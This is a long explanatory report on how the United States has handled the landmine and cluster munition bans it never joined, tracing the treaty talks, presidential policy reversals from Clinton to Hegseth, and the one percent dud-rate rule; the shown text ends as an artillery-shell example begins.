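# United States practice under the landmine and cluster munition bans it never joined

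## What do the two treaties ban, and why did the United States stay out?

The United States has joined neither the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also known as the Ottawa Convention, which bans antipersonnel landmines, nor the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer the banned weapons. The Mine Ban Treaty had 162 members in November 2026, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by the British demining charity MAG. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) lists 112 members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions and twelve more states that have signed it without ratifying. Although it stayed out of both treaties, the United States used, made and exported very few of either weapon for about two decades. That restraint has weakened since 2023, when it began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine.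 The US record is a test of whether a treaty can influence a great power that refuses to join it. Campaigners who want bans on autonomous weapons and some other uses of artificial intelligence face the same problem.

### The weapons

An antipersonnel mine is a small explosive charge that a person sets off by stepping on it, catching a tripwire or coming close. *Anti-personnel landmines*, a teaching text from EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning, explains that most survivors need an amputation and that a mine can stay active for decades. Mines that last this way are called persistent. Non-persistent mines have a timer that blows them up after some hours or days. If the timer fails, the battery runs flat and leaves the mine inert. American policy has relied on this difference since the 1990s.

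Anti-vehicle mines (soldiers often say anti-tank mines) hold a much larger charge than antipersonnel mines and react to the weight or magnetic field of a vehicle. Someone on foot will usually pass over one unharmed, but a bus or tractor will set it off. Enemy engineers can lift anti-vehicle mines by hand, so armies protect the mines. They may fit an anti-handling device, which fires when someone tampers with the mine, or lay antipersonnel mines among the anti-vehicle ones. A mixed system lays both types in a single delivery. The American Gator, a dispenser dropped from aircraft, scatters 72 anti-vehicle and 22 antipersonnel mines, all non-persistent, over the same ground.

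A cluster munition is a bomb, shell, rocket or missile that opens, usually in the air, and spreads smaller explosives called submunitions over a wide area. The attack can kill anyone in that area, including civilians, and submunitions that fail to explode remain on the ground, where they endanger civilians much as mines do. The share of submunitions that fail to explode is called the dud rate.

Campaign coalitions count the victims in two yearly reports. Landmine Monitor 2026 recorded at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other unexploded ordnance in 2025, about 84% of them civilians. Since 1999, children have made up 36% of the civilian casualties whose age was known, according to the Associated Press report in The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Cluster munitions caused 1,063 recorded casualties in 2025, 946 from attacks and 117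 from remnants, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026). At least 927 of these casualties were in Ukraine, and the proportions reflect the ongoing war there. In Laos, which American aircraft bombed heavily until 1973, leftover submunitions still kill farmers and children.

### What the treaties forbid

Article 1 of the Mine Ban Treaty commits each member "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer antipersonnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. The treaty, published by the United Nations Mine Action Service as *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, gives members four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their mined land, though they may ask for more time to clear. They may keep the minimum number of mines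 needed to train deminers. Article 19 bars reservations, which would let a state join the treaty but exempt itself from parts of it.

The treaty defines an antipersonnel mine as one designed to explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person. A mine designed to be set off by a vehicle remains lawful, even with an anti-handling device attached. The treaty does not distinguish between persistent and non-persistent mines, so an antipersonnel mine that destroys itself after four hours is still illegal for members.

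The later treaty copies this structure. In the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), the text that negotiators adopted, a cluster munition is a conventional munition that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. Members have eight years to destroy stocks and ten to clear land, again with possible extensions. The definition leaves out munitions that release only flares, smoke or chaff, those with purely electronic effects, and those that serve only for air defence. It also leaves out a small class of advanced weapons, provided that they meet all of five conditions:

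- the munition holds fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it if self-destruction fails.

The secretariat of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) describes these as exclusions from the definition and says the ban itself has no exceptions. A state therefore cannot justify a weapon that meets the definition by citing military need. It also cannot cite reliability, because the convention sets no acceptable dud rate. A shell with 88 submunitions is illegal for members even if only one submunition in a thousand fails.

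Article 1 also excludes mines from the convention. Only the Mine Ban Treaty can therefore cover a dispenser that scatters mines, and neither treaty covers one that scatters only anti-vehicle mines.

| Weapon | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Antipersonnel mine, persistent or not | Bans it | Does not apply |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Does not apply | Does not apply |
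| Mixed system such as Gator | Bans its antipersonnel mines | Does not apply |
| Cluster munition | Does not apply | Bans it |
| Munition that meets all five conditions | Does not apply | Does not apply |

### The mine talks of 1997

Governments first tried to address landmines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that limits particular arms through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In May 1996 they agreed to restrict landmines, through the Amended Mines Protocol, but not to ban them. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by calling on states to sign a ban by the end of 1997. Austria already had a draft, and a core group of sympathetic governments continued the work (United Nations, 2010). States that wanted a ban could now write one without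 the consent of the others, which could choose whether to join.

The United States joined the negotiations late, announcing on 18 August 1997 that it would attend the final round, which opened in Oslo two weeks later. Leklem reported in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty* that the United States wanted an exception for mines in Korea and a change to the definition that would exempt its mixed systems. At Oslo it also sought a long deferral and a right to leave the treaty if attacked.

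Contemporary accounts disagree about which mines the nine-year deferral the United States sought would cover. Garamone's Defense Department story, *U.S. Will Not Sign Land Mine Ban* (1997), described nine years to phase out antipersonnel mines generally, while RFE/RL (1997) tied the nine years to Korea. In The White House's *Remarks by the President on Land Mines* (1997), Bill Clinton complained that the treaty lacked a transition period for American antipersonnel mines, "including in Korea", and gave 2006 as the date under negotiation for Korea. His remarks largely settle the disagreement, since they indicate that the request covered all the mines and that Korea was the case that needed the full nine years.

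To save the mixed systems, American negotiators proposed widening the term "anti-handling device" to cover an antipersonnel mine lying "near" an anti-tank mine. Other delegations asked what "near" meant. One negotiator compared the idea to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow", according to Velin's account of the conference, *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (1997).

Australia, Germany and Spain would have accepted some of the American proposals. Most delegations, especially those from heavily mined countries, would not, and the conference rules favoured them. Decisions required a two-thirds majority rather than consensus. African states, including Angola and Mozambique, made up about a third of the participants and stayed united, which was enough to block the proposals. The chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, never had to call a vote. Delegates also argued that Russia and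 China would stay out of any clear ban, so weakening the text for the United States would gain only one signature. Clinton and the Canadian prime minister discussed dropping everything except the deferral in a late-night telephone call, and a 24-hour delay allowed time to look for support. The United States withdrew its proposals on 17 September, and the conference approved the draft the same day.

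The treaty's rule on wartime withdrawal was close to the opposite of what the United States had asked for. Under Article 20, a member may leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when that period ends, it remains bound by the treaty until the war is over.

Clinton gave two reasons for refusing to sign. In Korea, 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced an army of a million men 27 miles from Seoul, and mines along the border would slow an attack until reinforcements came. Those mines lay in marked fields with no villages nearby, so in his view they did not add to the humanitarian problem. He also objected that the treaty would deprive American forces of their anti-tank mines while expressly permitting those of other countries. He was partly right. The treaty does not ban any country's anti-vehicle mines, but it does ban the antipersonnel mines packed in with American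 ones. The United States therefore could not keep its systems intact, while European armies that relied on anti-handling devices could.

Later accounts of why the United States stayed out tend to mention only Korea. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson 2026) is typical. Clinton's own account suggests that the mixed systems were the firmer obstacle. He asked for time for Korea, but said he "could never agree" to go without anti-tank weapons, and he had in mind the border of Iraq and Kuwait as much as the outskirts of Seoul.

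### The cluster munition talks of 2007 and 2008

The cluster munition ban followed the same sequence ten years later, but the United States did not take part in the negotiations. In November 2006, CCW members failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo, where in February 2007 they committed to concluding a ban by the end of 2008. A conference in Wellington in February 2008 forwarded a draft to Dublin, according to a United Nations conference document, and negotiators there adopted the convention on 30 May. It entered into force on 1 August 2010.

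The United States stayed out of the Oslo Process and called for talks within the CCW instead. It argued that the CCW included the main producers and users, including Russia and China, and that a treaty without them would change little on the battlefield. American officials also said cluster munitions remained useful against forces spread over a wide area, and warned that a ban on assisting others could expose allied soldiers to prosecution after joint operations. In response to this last concern, negotiators in Dublin added Article 21, which lets members take part in operations with states outside the treaty.

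Clinton had made the argument about producers in 1997, when he promised to seek a mine ban in the Conference on Disarmament, another body that works by consensus. The argument has some force, because the Amended Mines Protocol binds Russia, China, India and Pakistan, none of which has joined the Mine Ban Treaty. But consensus gives a veto to the states whose weapons are in question. The Conference on Disarmament never produced a mine treaty. CCW members negotiated on cluster munitions for nearly seven weeks in 2008 without agreeing on a text, and their effort collapsed in 2011.

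### What a state outside the treaties owes

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. A state that has signed but not ratified a treaty must avoid defeating its purpose, but the United States signed neither treaty and so does not have that duty. It could still join either one by accession, the route for states that did not sign in time. A rule can also bind non-members as customary law if states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it, but the United States has not accepted that either ban has become customary law. The general laws of war still apply to it. Whatever weapon they choose, American commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants, refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive, and take precautions.

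The United States has further duties on mines because it ratified the Amended Mines Protocol in 1999. The protocol requires antipersonnel mines to contain enough metal for ordinary detectors to find them. Forces may lay persistent antipersonnel mines only inside marked, fenced and monitored areas. Antipersonnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must self-destruct, with a backup that deactivates any that fail to do so. No more than one in ten may remain after 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Scattered anti-vehicle mines must have these features only "to the extent feasible". Parties must also record minefields, warn civilians where circumstances permit, clear the mines once active hostilities end, and never transfer mines to armed groups.

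These rules allow almost everything Clinton wanted to protect in 1997. The fenced fields in Korea comply, and so do non-persistent mixed systems if they work as designed. Clinton said that in thousands of tests every self-destructing mine had gone off on schedule except one, which was an hour late. Legal duty therefore does not explain why the United States has restricted its mines more than the protocol requires. This is even clearer for cluster munitions, because no treaty specific to them binds the United States.

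### Stigma, the boomerang and the life cycle of norms

Campaigners' usual explanation is stigma, meaning shared disapproval that damages a state's reputation if it uses or owns a weapon, whether or not it is legally bound. States outside a treaty can share that disapproval. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly backed the Convention on Cluster Munitions by 131 votes to 2, with 41 abstentions, and the convention's secretariat counts 20 states outside it that have supported the yearly resolution every time since 2021. But a government risks little by voting for a resolution, and its vote doesn't show for certain what its army would do in a war.

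Two theories from 1998 describe how disapproval might change a government's conduct. In *Activists Beyond Borders*, the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink set out the boomerang pattern. When campaigners cannot influence a government directly, they pass information to allies abroad, and foreign governments and organisations then put pressure on it. The pressure may be material, such as a threat to aid or trade, or moral, which works by shaming the government. Both kinds require a vulnerable target, one that needs something others can withhold or cares what they think of it.

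In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divided the development of a norm into three stages. First, advocates persuade a number of governments to adopt it. Once about a third of all states have done so, including some that are especially important to the norm's purpose, it reaches a tipping point and other states follow in a cascade, largely for legitimacy and esteem. Finally, states internalise the norm and stop debating it. Landmines were one of the article's examples. Some 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and the rush to sign came within months.

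The United States fits both theories badly. Few governments can threaten its aid or trade, so the boomerang model can work only through moral pressure. The model also assumes that activists go abroad because they lack access at home, but American campaigners had a champion in Senator Patrick Leahy, whom Clinton praised by name in the same remarks in which he refused to sign the landmine treaty. Under the life cycle model, we would expect states caught in a cascade to adopt the norm, but a large power with its own sources of prestige can decline to. If such a state changes its conduct anyway, the norm may have had more influence than the theory requires. But a rich army may also give up a weapon because it has found better ones, and it is hard to tell from outside which of these happened.

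Clinton's remarks hint that reputation already mattered somewhat. A reporter asked whether it pained him to be in the company of Russia, China, Iran and Iraq, which were not going to sign either. He replied, "No, we're not in their company," and said that the United States, without a treaty, had stopped making, selling and using persistent mines and had destroyed 1.5 million of them.

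## How did American landmine policy change from one president to the next?

In 1997, Clinton insisted that the United States was not in the company of the other holdouts, defending rules he had mostly written himself. Presidents and defense secretaries have set nearly all American landmine policy since then, and their successors have kept rewriting it. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, counted seven policy statements between 1996 and 2024, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added another in December 2025. Administrations have disagreed mainly over which mines to restrict. Democratic presidents have moved towards giving up antipersonnel mines, which the Mine Ban Treaty bans. Republican administrations have given up persistent mines of every type and left commanders free to use the rest.

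### The moratorium and Clinton's promise

Congress acted first, with a law of 23 October 1992, sponsored by Senator Leahy, that stopped exports of antipersonnel mines for a year. Congress then extended the moratorium several times. The Monitor's *United States* (2020), a country profile from the project behind Landmine Monitor, reports that the United States exported more than 5.6 million antipersonnel mines to 38 countries between 1969 and 1992. Under the moratorium, American forces could still make, keep and use mines.

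In September 1994 the United States became the first country to call for the "eventual elimination" of antipersonnel mines, though Clinton gave no date. In his first directive, in 1996, he ordered American forces to stop using persistent antipersonnel mines except in Korea and for training, and to destroy the stocks they no longer needed. They could keep using non-persistent mines until an international ban took effect. American negotiators took this position to Oslo the next year.

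Clinton issued his second directive in 1998, after he had refused to sign the treaty. It committed American forces to stop using antipersonnel mines, including non-persistent ones, outside Korea by 2003, but exempted those in mixed systems. The United States would join the treaty by 2006 if the Pentagon had found and fielded suitable alternatives to its antipersonnel mines and its mixed systems. The promise depended on the department that had argued for keeping the weapons, and its deadline was more than five years after Clinton would leave office.

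### Bush changes the category

George W. Bush abandoned the goal of joining the landmine ban in February 2004. His administration argued that mines that stay live after the fighting harm civilians, and that persistent anti-vehicle mines are as much a part of that problem as persistent antipersonnel mines. After 2010, American forces would use no persistent mines of either type. Until then they could use persistent antipersonnel mines only in Korea, and persistent anti-vehicle mines elsewhere only with the president's approval. They could use non-persistent mines of both types anywhere, with no end date.

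This policy was stricter than the Mine Ban Treaty on anti-vehicle mines. It also suited the American arsenal, because Gator and the other scatterable systems were already non-persistent. The United States therefore gave up its older mines and kept the ones it had refused to bargain away at Oslo.

### Obama returns to the treaty's category

Barack Obama's administration took five years to review the policy and announced the first results on 27 June 2014, the last day of a treaty review conference in Mozambique. The law and security site Just Security listed three elements: an immediate end to producing or acquiring antipersonnel mines, a Pentagon study of alternatives and of the effects of doing without them, and a promise to look for a way to join the treaty eventually. The administration limited use separately that September, according to Inkstick's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to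 Landmines*. American forces would no longer use antipersonnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. The government would destroy stocks it did not need for South Korea's defence and, except in Korea, would not help other states do anything the treaty forbids. Obama formalised the policy in a directive, PPD-37, in January 2016.

The Obama White House openly gave the treaty as a reason. In its September fact sheet, quoted in *Trump Administration Authorizes U.S. Military Use of Non-persistent Landmines* (*American Journal of International Law*, 2020), it spoke of "closer alignment with a global humanitarian movement". The claim had some substance, because Obama's terms followed the treaty's prohibitions closely, except in Korea.

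Had later presidents left Obama's policy alone, the United States would also have run out of working antipersonnel mines in about 2034, including those it was keeping for Korea. Non-persistent mines rely on batteries with a shelf life of 36 years, and the policy ruled out replacing the batteries or extending their life. American factories last made antipersonnel mines in 1997. According to The Monitor, a Pentagon spokesman said in 2014 that the stock of just over three million mines would start to become unusable in about ten years and would be completely unusable ten years after that.

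### Trump reverses Obama, and Biden reverses Trump

Donald Trump cancelled PPD-37 on 31 January 2020. The White House said that Obama's restrictions could put American troops at "a severe disadvantage". On the same day Mark Esper, the defense secretary, signed the replacement, the Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020). It allowed American forces to use non-persistent mines anywhere in the world and to acquire new ones. The power to authorise mines passed to the combatant commanders, the eleven senior officers who run American military operations. They could do so when mines were necessary for success in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", and had to notify the secretary only afterwards.

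That condition excluded very little. When reporters asked what counted as an exceptional circumstance, the Pentagon official presenting the policy replied that "war is exceptional". They also asked for a case from the previous four years in which mines would have spared American troops a severe disadvantage. The official offered none and called it "a matter of risk". The Pentagon's stated basis for keeping antipersonnel mines was a study that found a "critical capability gap". Obama had ordered this study of alternatives in 2014 to help the United States give up the mines, and the Pentagon finished it in 2018, under Trump.

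Joe Biden left Trump's policy in force for his first 17 months. In April 2021 a Pentagon spokesman told reporters that it "remains unchanged", although the department had begun to review it (Roque 2021, for the defence publisher Janes). In June 2022 Biden replaced it with National Security Memorandum 17 (NSM-17), which again ended all production and acquisition of antipersonnel mines, and their use outside Korea. It permitted transfers only for detecting, removing or destroying mines. The Washington Post later reported that the administration had also worked to destroy mines it did not need for Korea.

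FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group in Washington, says the aim of NSM-17 is to eventually join the treaty. In a statement released by the civilian protection group CIVIC (2022), the American campaign coalition welcomed it as a first step toward joining, but no further step followed. The Pentagon did not issue its implementing rules until March 2023, and in November 2024 Biden approved sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which his policy did not allow.

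### The policies compared

The Obama and Biden limits in the table cover only antipersonnel mines, except for the ban on persistent mines that both presidents inherited. The 2004, 2020 and 2025 limits cover both antipersonnel and anti-vehicle mines unless a cell names only one type.

| | Clinton 1996–98 | Bush 2004 | Obama 2014–16 | Trump 2020 | Biden 2022 | Hegseth 2025 (interim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
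| Permitted use | Non-persistent mines; persistent ones in Korea | Non-persistent mines | Defence of South Korea | Non-persistent mines in major contingencies or exceptional circumstances | Defence of South Korea | Same as 2020 |
| Geographic limits | Korea only from 2003, except mixed systems | None on non-persistent mines | Korean Peninsula only | None | Korean Peninsula only | None |
| Persistent mines | Antipersonnel ones barred outside Korea | All barred after 2010 | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |
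| Production | Non-persistent only | Non-persistent only | Barred | Non-persistent only | Barred | Non-persistent only |
| Transfer | Moratorium bars antipersonnel mines | Moratorium bars antipersonnel mines | No help to others outside Korea | Only as US law provides | Only for detection, removal or destruction | Only as US law provides; covers technology too |
| Stockpile destruction | Persistent antipersonnel mines not needed for Korea | Persistent mines | Mines not needed for Korea | Persistent mines in inactive stocks | Mines not needed for Korea | Only inoperable or unsafe mines |
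| Who may authorise use | Unclear | President, for persistent anti-vehicle mines outside Korea until 2010 | Civilian leaders | Combatant commanders | Civilian leaders | Combatant commanders |
| Joining the treaty | By 2006, if alternatives were ready | Rejected | A goal, with no date | Not a goal | A goal, with no date | Not a goal |

### The memo of December 2025

Trump rescinded NSM-17 during his second term, and on 2 December 2025 Hegseth signed a memo that withdrew the Pentagon's 2023 rules and ordered a review. The Department of War (2025), which the administration had renamed from the Defense Department, attached an interim policy that took effect immediately. The Washington Post revealed the memo on 19 December in a report that the Daily Herald also published as *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*.

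Most of the interim policy repeats Esper's 2020 text, often word for word. It has no geographic limits. Combatant commanders can again authorize the use of mines only in major contingencies or exceptional circumstances, and must notify the secretary afterwards. American forces may not use or acquire persistent mines, apart from a small number for training deminers. Every activated mine, whether placed by hand or scattered by aircraft, must be built to self-destruct within 30 days and to deactivate if that fails. News reports that Hegseth had lifted the limits on landmines were therefore right about where American forces could use them and who could authorize it, but the limits on the mines themselves remained.

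Hegseth's changes to Esper's text are small, and most loosen it. Esper had promised "appropriate geographic limitations" in the rules for particular operations, and Hegseth changed this to "appropriate employment limitations". Esper had noted that some mines would destroy themselves within two or 48 hours, but Hegseth kept only the 30-day maximum. One addition favours civilians by mentioning advance warnings to them where circumstances permit, but the Amended Mines Protocol already required these.

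The largest change concerns old stockpiles. In 2020 the Pentagon was still destroying the persistent mines remaining in its inactive stockpiles. Under the 2025 policy it destroys only mines that are inoperable or unsafe, and keeps working persistent mines in storage even though no American commander may use them.

The memo gave officials 90 days, until 2 March 2026, to recommend a permanent policy. It set no date for Hegseth to sign one, and the interim policy runs until he does. He does not appear to have published a final policy by early December 2026. In a letter to Hegseth dated 3 April, *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked what the current policy was and whether it had changed. FCNL updated its guide after the reports of American mines in Iran that March and still treated the December 2025 shift as the latest. Hegseth could have signed a final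 text without releasing it, since the interim one stayed out of public view for 17 days. But from the available evidence, the interim policy appears to have been in force when the mines appeared in Iran and to remain in force now.

### Why each president could start again

All these policies were internal executive branch directives, which a president can issue without asking Congress and the next president can cancel in the same way. By 2020 each side also had an earlier policy to copy. Biden's policy closely resembled Obama's, and Hegseth's closely resembled Esper's.

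Joining the treaty or banning American use by statute could have made a policy reversal harder, but the United States has done neither. Joining requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and no president has asked for it. Congress came close to a statutory ban in 1996, when it enacted a one-year moratorium on the use of antipersonnel mines, to begin in February 1999. The Pentagon objected, and the moratorium never took effect. FCNL now asks Congress for a permanent ban on making, using, keeping and transferring antipersonnel mines, with no exception for Korea.

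If the United States had joined the treaty, a later president could still have withdrawn. Presidents have taken the country out of other treaties without a Senate vote, and Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, as Abramson reports. But those three countries had to give six months' notice and explain their reasons to the other members, while Hegseth needed only to sign a memo to change American policy.

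### The export moratorium after 2014

The 1992 moratorium is the exception, because Congress wrote it into law. It is uncertain whether it is still law. The last extension The Monitor cites, in a December 2007 spending act, prolonged the moratorium for six years, until 2014. The same profile describes the moratorium as continuing in 2020 but cites no later act. The Pentagon policies of 2020 and 2025 do not resolve the question, because both allow transfers only "as provided for under U.S. law" without naming any law.

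The statutory ban on exporting landmines probably lapsed in 2014, and later administrations went on refusing exports as a matter of policy. One indirect sign is that the Biden administration, in Abramson's account, called its transfer of mines to Ukraine a "limited exception" to its policy against transfers. A president can make an exception to his own policy, but he would need legal authority to override a binding moratorium, so the wording suggests that officials thought no statute prevented the transfer. It does not prove this, because Congress may have renewed the moratorium in a later spending act or given the president a way around it. FCNL describes the Ukraine transfers as breaking a 32-year ban on exports. That fairly describes American practice, but the ban may not have been law for the last ten of those years.

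### What survived every reversal

The most durable limit is the one on persistent mines. Clinton imposed it on antipersonnel mines outside Korea, Bush extended it to Korea and to anti-vehicle mines, and every administration since has kept it, along with the 30-day rule. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, both limits go beyond the Amended Mines Protocol. The United States also remains bound by the protocol, which it ratified, and no president has given up the right to use antipersonnel mines in Korea.

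The limit on persistent mines barely restricts American forces, which had none in their operational inventory by 2020, according to a Pentagon briefing that the trade site Army Recognition reproduced. The limits that Trump twice removed would have kept commanders from using about three million mines they did have. Stigma does not explain this pattern well. If shame over the weapon the treaty bans had governed American policy, the ban on antipersonnel mines should have lasted longer than a rule the Pentagon had devised to suit its own arsenal.

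Campaigners object that the surviving rule protects civilians less than its drafters suppose. FCNL cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War failed 150 times as often as the Pentagon had reported. The reported rate was so small that the actual rate may still have been low, and even unreliable timers leave fewer live mines behind than no timers. But Clinton had defended these mines as almost perfectly reliable, and those still in stock are now at least 29 years old. The Stimson Center adds that even a mine with a working 30-day timer can kill a child on any of those days.

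Even this rule may not survive the review. Hegseth listed five things he expected of the permanent policy, including no geographic limits and authority for combatant commanders, but the list does not include the ban on persistent mines or the 30-day rule. He did ask for a policy that limits the risk to non-combatants and complies with international law, and officials could meet both requests by keeping the two rules. But the Amended Mines Protocol would allow them to bring back persistent mines in fenced and monitored fields, and under the interim policy the Pentagon is no longer destroying working ones.

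## How did American cluster munition policy come to rest on a one percent dud rate?

Clinton defended American self-destructing mines on the ground that nearly all of them worked, and officials later defended cluster munitions in much the same way. They thought the main problem was submunitions that failed to explode, and that better fuzes would fix it. In May 2008, the month negotiators in Dublin adopted the ban, Stephen Mull of the State Department said the United States preferred "technological fixes" to giving the weapons up. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024), a background paper for members of Congress, quotes Mull and traces the policy that followed, which centered on a dud rate of one percent. The Pentagon first set that rate as a goal for new weapons, Congress then made it a condition of exports, and a defense secretary promised to apply it to American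 use as well. His successors dropped that promise before it took effect.

### A goal for new weapons

William Cohen, Clinton's last defense secretary, set the figure in a memo of 10 January 2001, ten days before the administration left office. He wanted future submunitions to work at least 99% of the time. Submunitions used in the Gulf and Kosovo had left a serious unexploded ordnance problem, and the Pentagon's models of a major war showed the same problem. That April, a Pentagon munitions official told fuze makers that the department asked for 99% because the technology for 100% did not exist (Melita, 2001, *A Viewpoint from OSD*). The one percent limit was therefore based on a judgement about engineering rather than an estimate of how many duds civilians could live among.

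The goal applied only to submunitions that reached full-rate production from about the end of 2004, and the Pentagon could waive it. Existing weapons, which made up nearly all of the stockpile, were exempt. In October 2004 the Pentagon told Congress that it held 5.5 million cluster munitions containing about 728 million submunitions. Human Rights Watch's *Time to Take Stock* (2005) reproduced the inventory by type. Only one type had a stated dud rate below one percent, an improved version of the CBU-105, an Air Force bomb whose submunitions use infrared sensors to find vehicles. The Air Force had 899 of the improved bombs, which held about one in 81,000 of the listed submunitions. The bomb's maker, Textron, later stopped production.

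Cost helps to explain the exemption. For 2005 the Army asked for $42.2 million to fit self-destruct devices to 820,800 artillery submunitions, or about $51 each. At that price, refitting the whole stock would have cost about $37 billion. This is a crude extrapolation, because bombs and rockets need different work from shells, but *Munitions System Reliability* (2005), a study by the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's outside advisers, also projected a cost in the billions.

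Cohen's goal affected what the services bought. The Navy suspended production of a glide bomb filled with submunitions while its manufacturer looked for a way to lower the dud rate. In December 2008 the Army decided to stop buying a cluster warhead for its guided rockets because up to 5% of the submunitions failed.

### What the export law demands

Congress applied the one percent figure to exports in December 2007, in the spending act for fiscal 2008. Aviation Week's *Ban on cluster bombs sales in FY '08 omnibus package* called it a temporary victory for the weapon's critics, since the restriction ran only through the following September. Senators Patrick Leahy and Dianne Feinstein put the restriction into the 2009 spending act, which Obama signed on 11 March. Human Rights Watch's *US Cluster Bomb Exports Banned* (2009) called the new ban permanent, but Congress repeated it in later spending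 acts until at least March 2024, which suggests that legislators did not want to rely on the 2009 text alone.

The law covers military aid for cluster munitions, export licences, and any sale or transfer of the weapons or their technology. In the version that Obama signed in December 2009, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, the government may do none of these things unless:

- the submunitions, after arming, leave no more than one percent unexploded "across the range of intended operational environments"; and
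- the agreement with the recipient specifies that it will use the munitions only against clearly defined military targets, and not where civilians are known to be present or normally live.

Under the first condition, a shell must have a dud rate of no more than one percent wherever an army means to fire it. If that includes forest or mud, a good result on a dry range is not enough. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Limits Clusters; Global Efforts Ongoing*, the law blocked the transfer of nearly the entire American cluster munition arsenal.

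It does not restrict what American forces may fire. Feinstein and Representative James McGovern introduced bills in February 2009 that would have applied the same conditions to American use, but Congress did not pass them.

Section 614 of the Foreign Assistance Act lets a president override the export law, including its one percent rule, without a vote in Congress. To give cluster munitions away as aid, he must determine that the aid is "important to the security interests of the United States". To sell them, he must determine that the sale is vital to national security interests, and send that finding in writing to the Speaker of the House and the chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He can delegate either decision to the secretary of state. The Biden administration used the aid provision for the cluster shells it sent to Ukraine from July 2023. The Congressional Research Service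 reports that in January 2021 Biden had authorised his secretary of state to decide whether up to $6.8 million in sales of cluster munition technology to South Korea met the test for sales.

### Gates promises to apply it to American use

Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed a broader policy on 19 June 2008, less than three weeks after the Dublin conference. Fox News' *Pentagon to Change Cluster Bomb Policy Amid Pressure* linked it to growing international pressure. Gates rejected the treaty's approach, writing that eliminating all cluster munitions was "unacceptable" (quoted in Cassanos, 2008, *Cluster Bomb Treaty's Moral Force May Deter U.S*, IPS news agency). But he promised that after 2018 American forces would use no cluster munition that left more than one percent of its submunitions unexploded, and he allowed no waivers. Until then, a combatant commander would have to approve any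 use of munitions that exceeded that rate.

After Britain and Australia asked what the policy meant, the State Department cabled answers to its embassies. The cable, *Q&A on New DoD Cluster Munitions Policy* (2008), attributed the ten-year wait to the time needed to develop and buy replacements. The armed services that wanted the weapons would each check their own against the one percent standard, including after use in the field, and correct any shortfall. The cable also shows that the American definition of a cluster munition was wider than the treaty's, since it included the German SMArt 155, an artillery shell that the treaty leaves out.

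Leahy complained that Gates had put off Cohen's goal by ten years. This was a little unfair, because Cohen had restricted only future production, while Gates proposed to stop using weapons already in the stockpile.

Campaigners had a stronger objection to exports. Gates allowed transfers of the older munitions until 2018 if the recipients agreed not to use them after that year, and Cassanos described exports as a way to reduce the stock. The State Department replied that all existing legal restrictions would still apply. That was true in July 2008, but the restriction in force was due to expire in September. The act of March 2009 made the reply more convincing.

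Obama's administration kept the Gates policy and said in November 2011 that it would continue to carry it out.

### Shanahan drops the deadline

The ban on use was to begin on 1 January 2019. On 30 November 2017 Patrick Shanahan, Trump's deputy defense secretary, replaced the policy with one that had no deadline. The services would keep their existing cluster munitions until they had enough better ones, and combatant commanders could still approve the use of munitions with dud rates above one percent. The Congressional Research Service's summary limits this power to "extreme situations", but its detailed account of the memo applies that condition only to accepting such munitions from elsewhere, so commanders may have had more freedom than the summary implies.

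New purchases still had to meet the one percent standard or have "advanced features" that reduce the danger from duds. The export law still applied, and Shanahan said the department would transfer cluster munitions only as that law provided.

The Pentagon said that meeting the deadline would open "a critical capability gap" (Doubleday 2017, *DOD to retain stockpiles of 'relatively safe' cluster munitions*). Shanahan wrote that potential adversaries had grown more capable and that several years of budgets had provided too little for replacements. He and the admiral commanding American forces in the Pacific also cited a possible war with North Korea. In the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, the analyst Ryan Boone defended the change as "a stop-gap measure" that mostly kept to the 2008 memo. Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster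 Munitions* (2017) described the change as an endorsement of weapons that most of the world had rejected.

Boone was right that the standard for new weapons largely survived. But the danger came from the old stockpile, and only Gates's deadline would have taken it out of use. The Pentagon had also helped create the gap it cited. It had known since 2008 that it would need replacements by the end of 2018, but the Army did not order a new cluster shell, the XM1208, until 2025.

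### What 10,000 shells leave behind

The M483A1 is a 155-millimetre artillery shell that releases 88 submunitions designed to kill people and pierce light armour. The Army and Marine Corps held almost four million shells of this family in 2004. Firing 10,000 M483A1 shells would scatter 880,000 submunitions, and the estimated number of duds depends on which source's dud rate is used.

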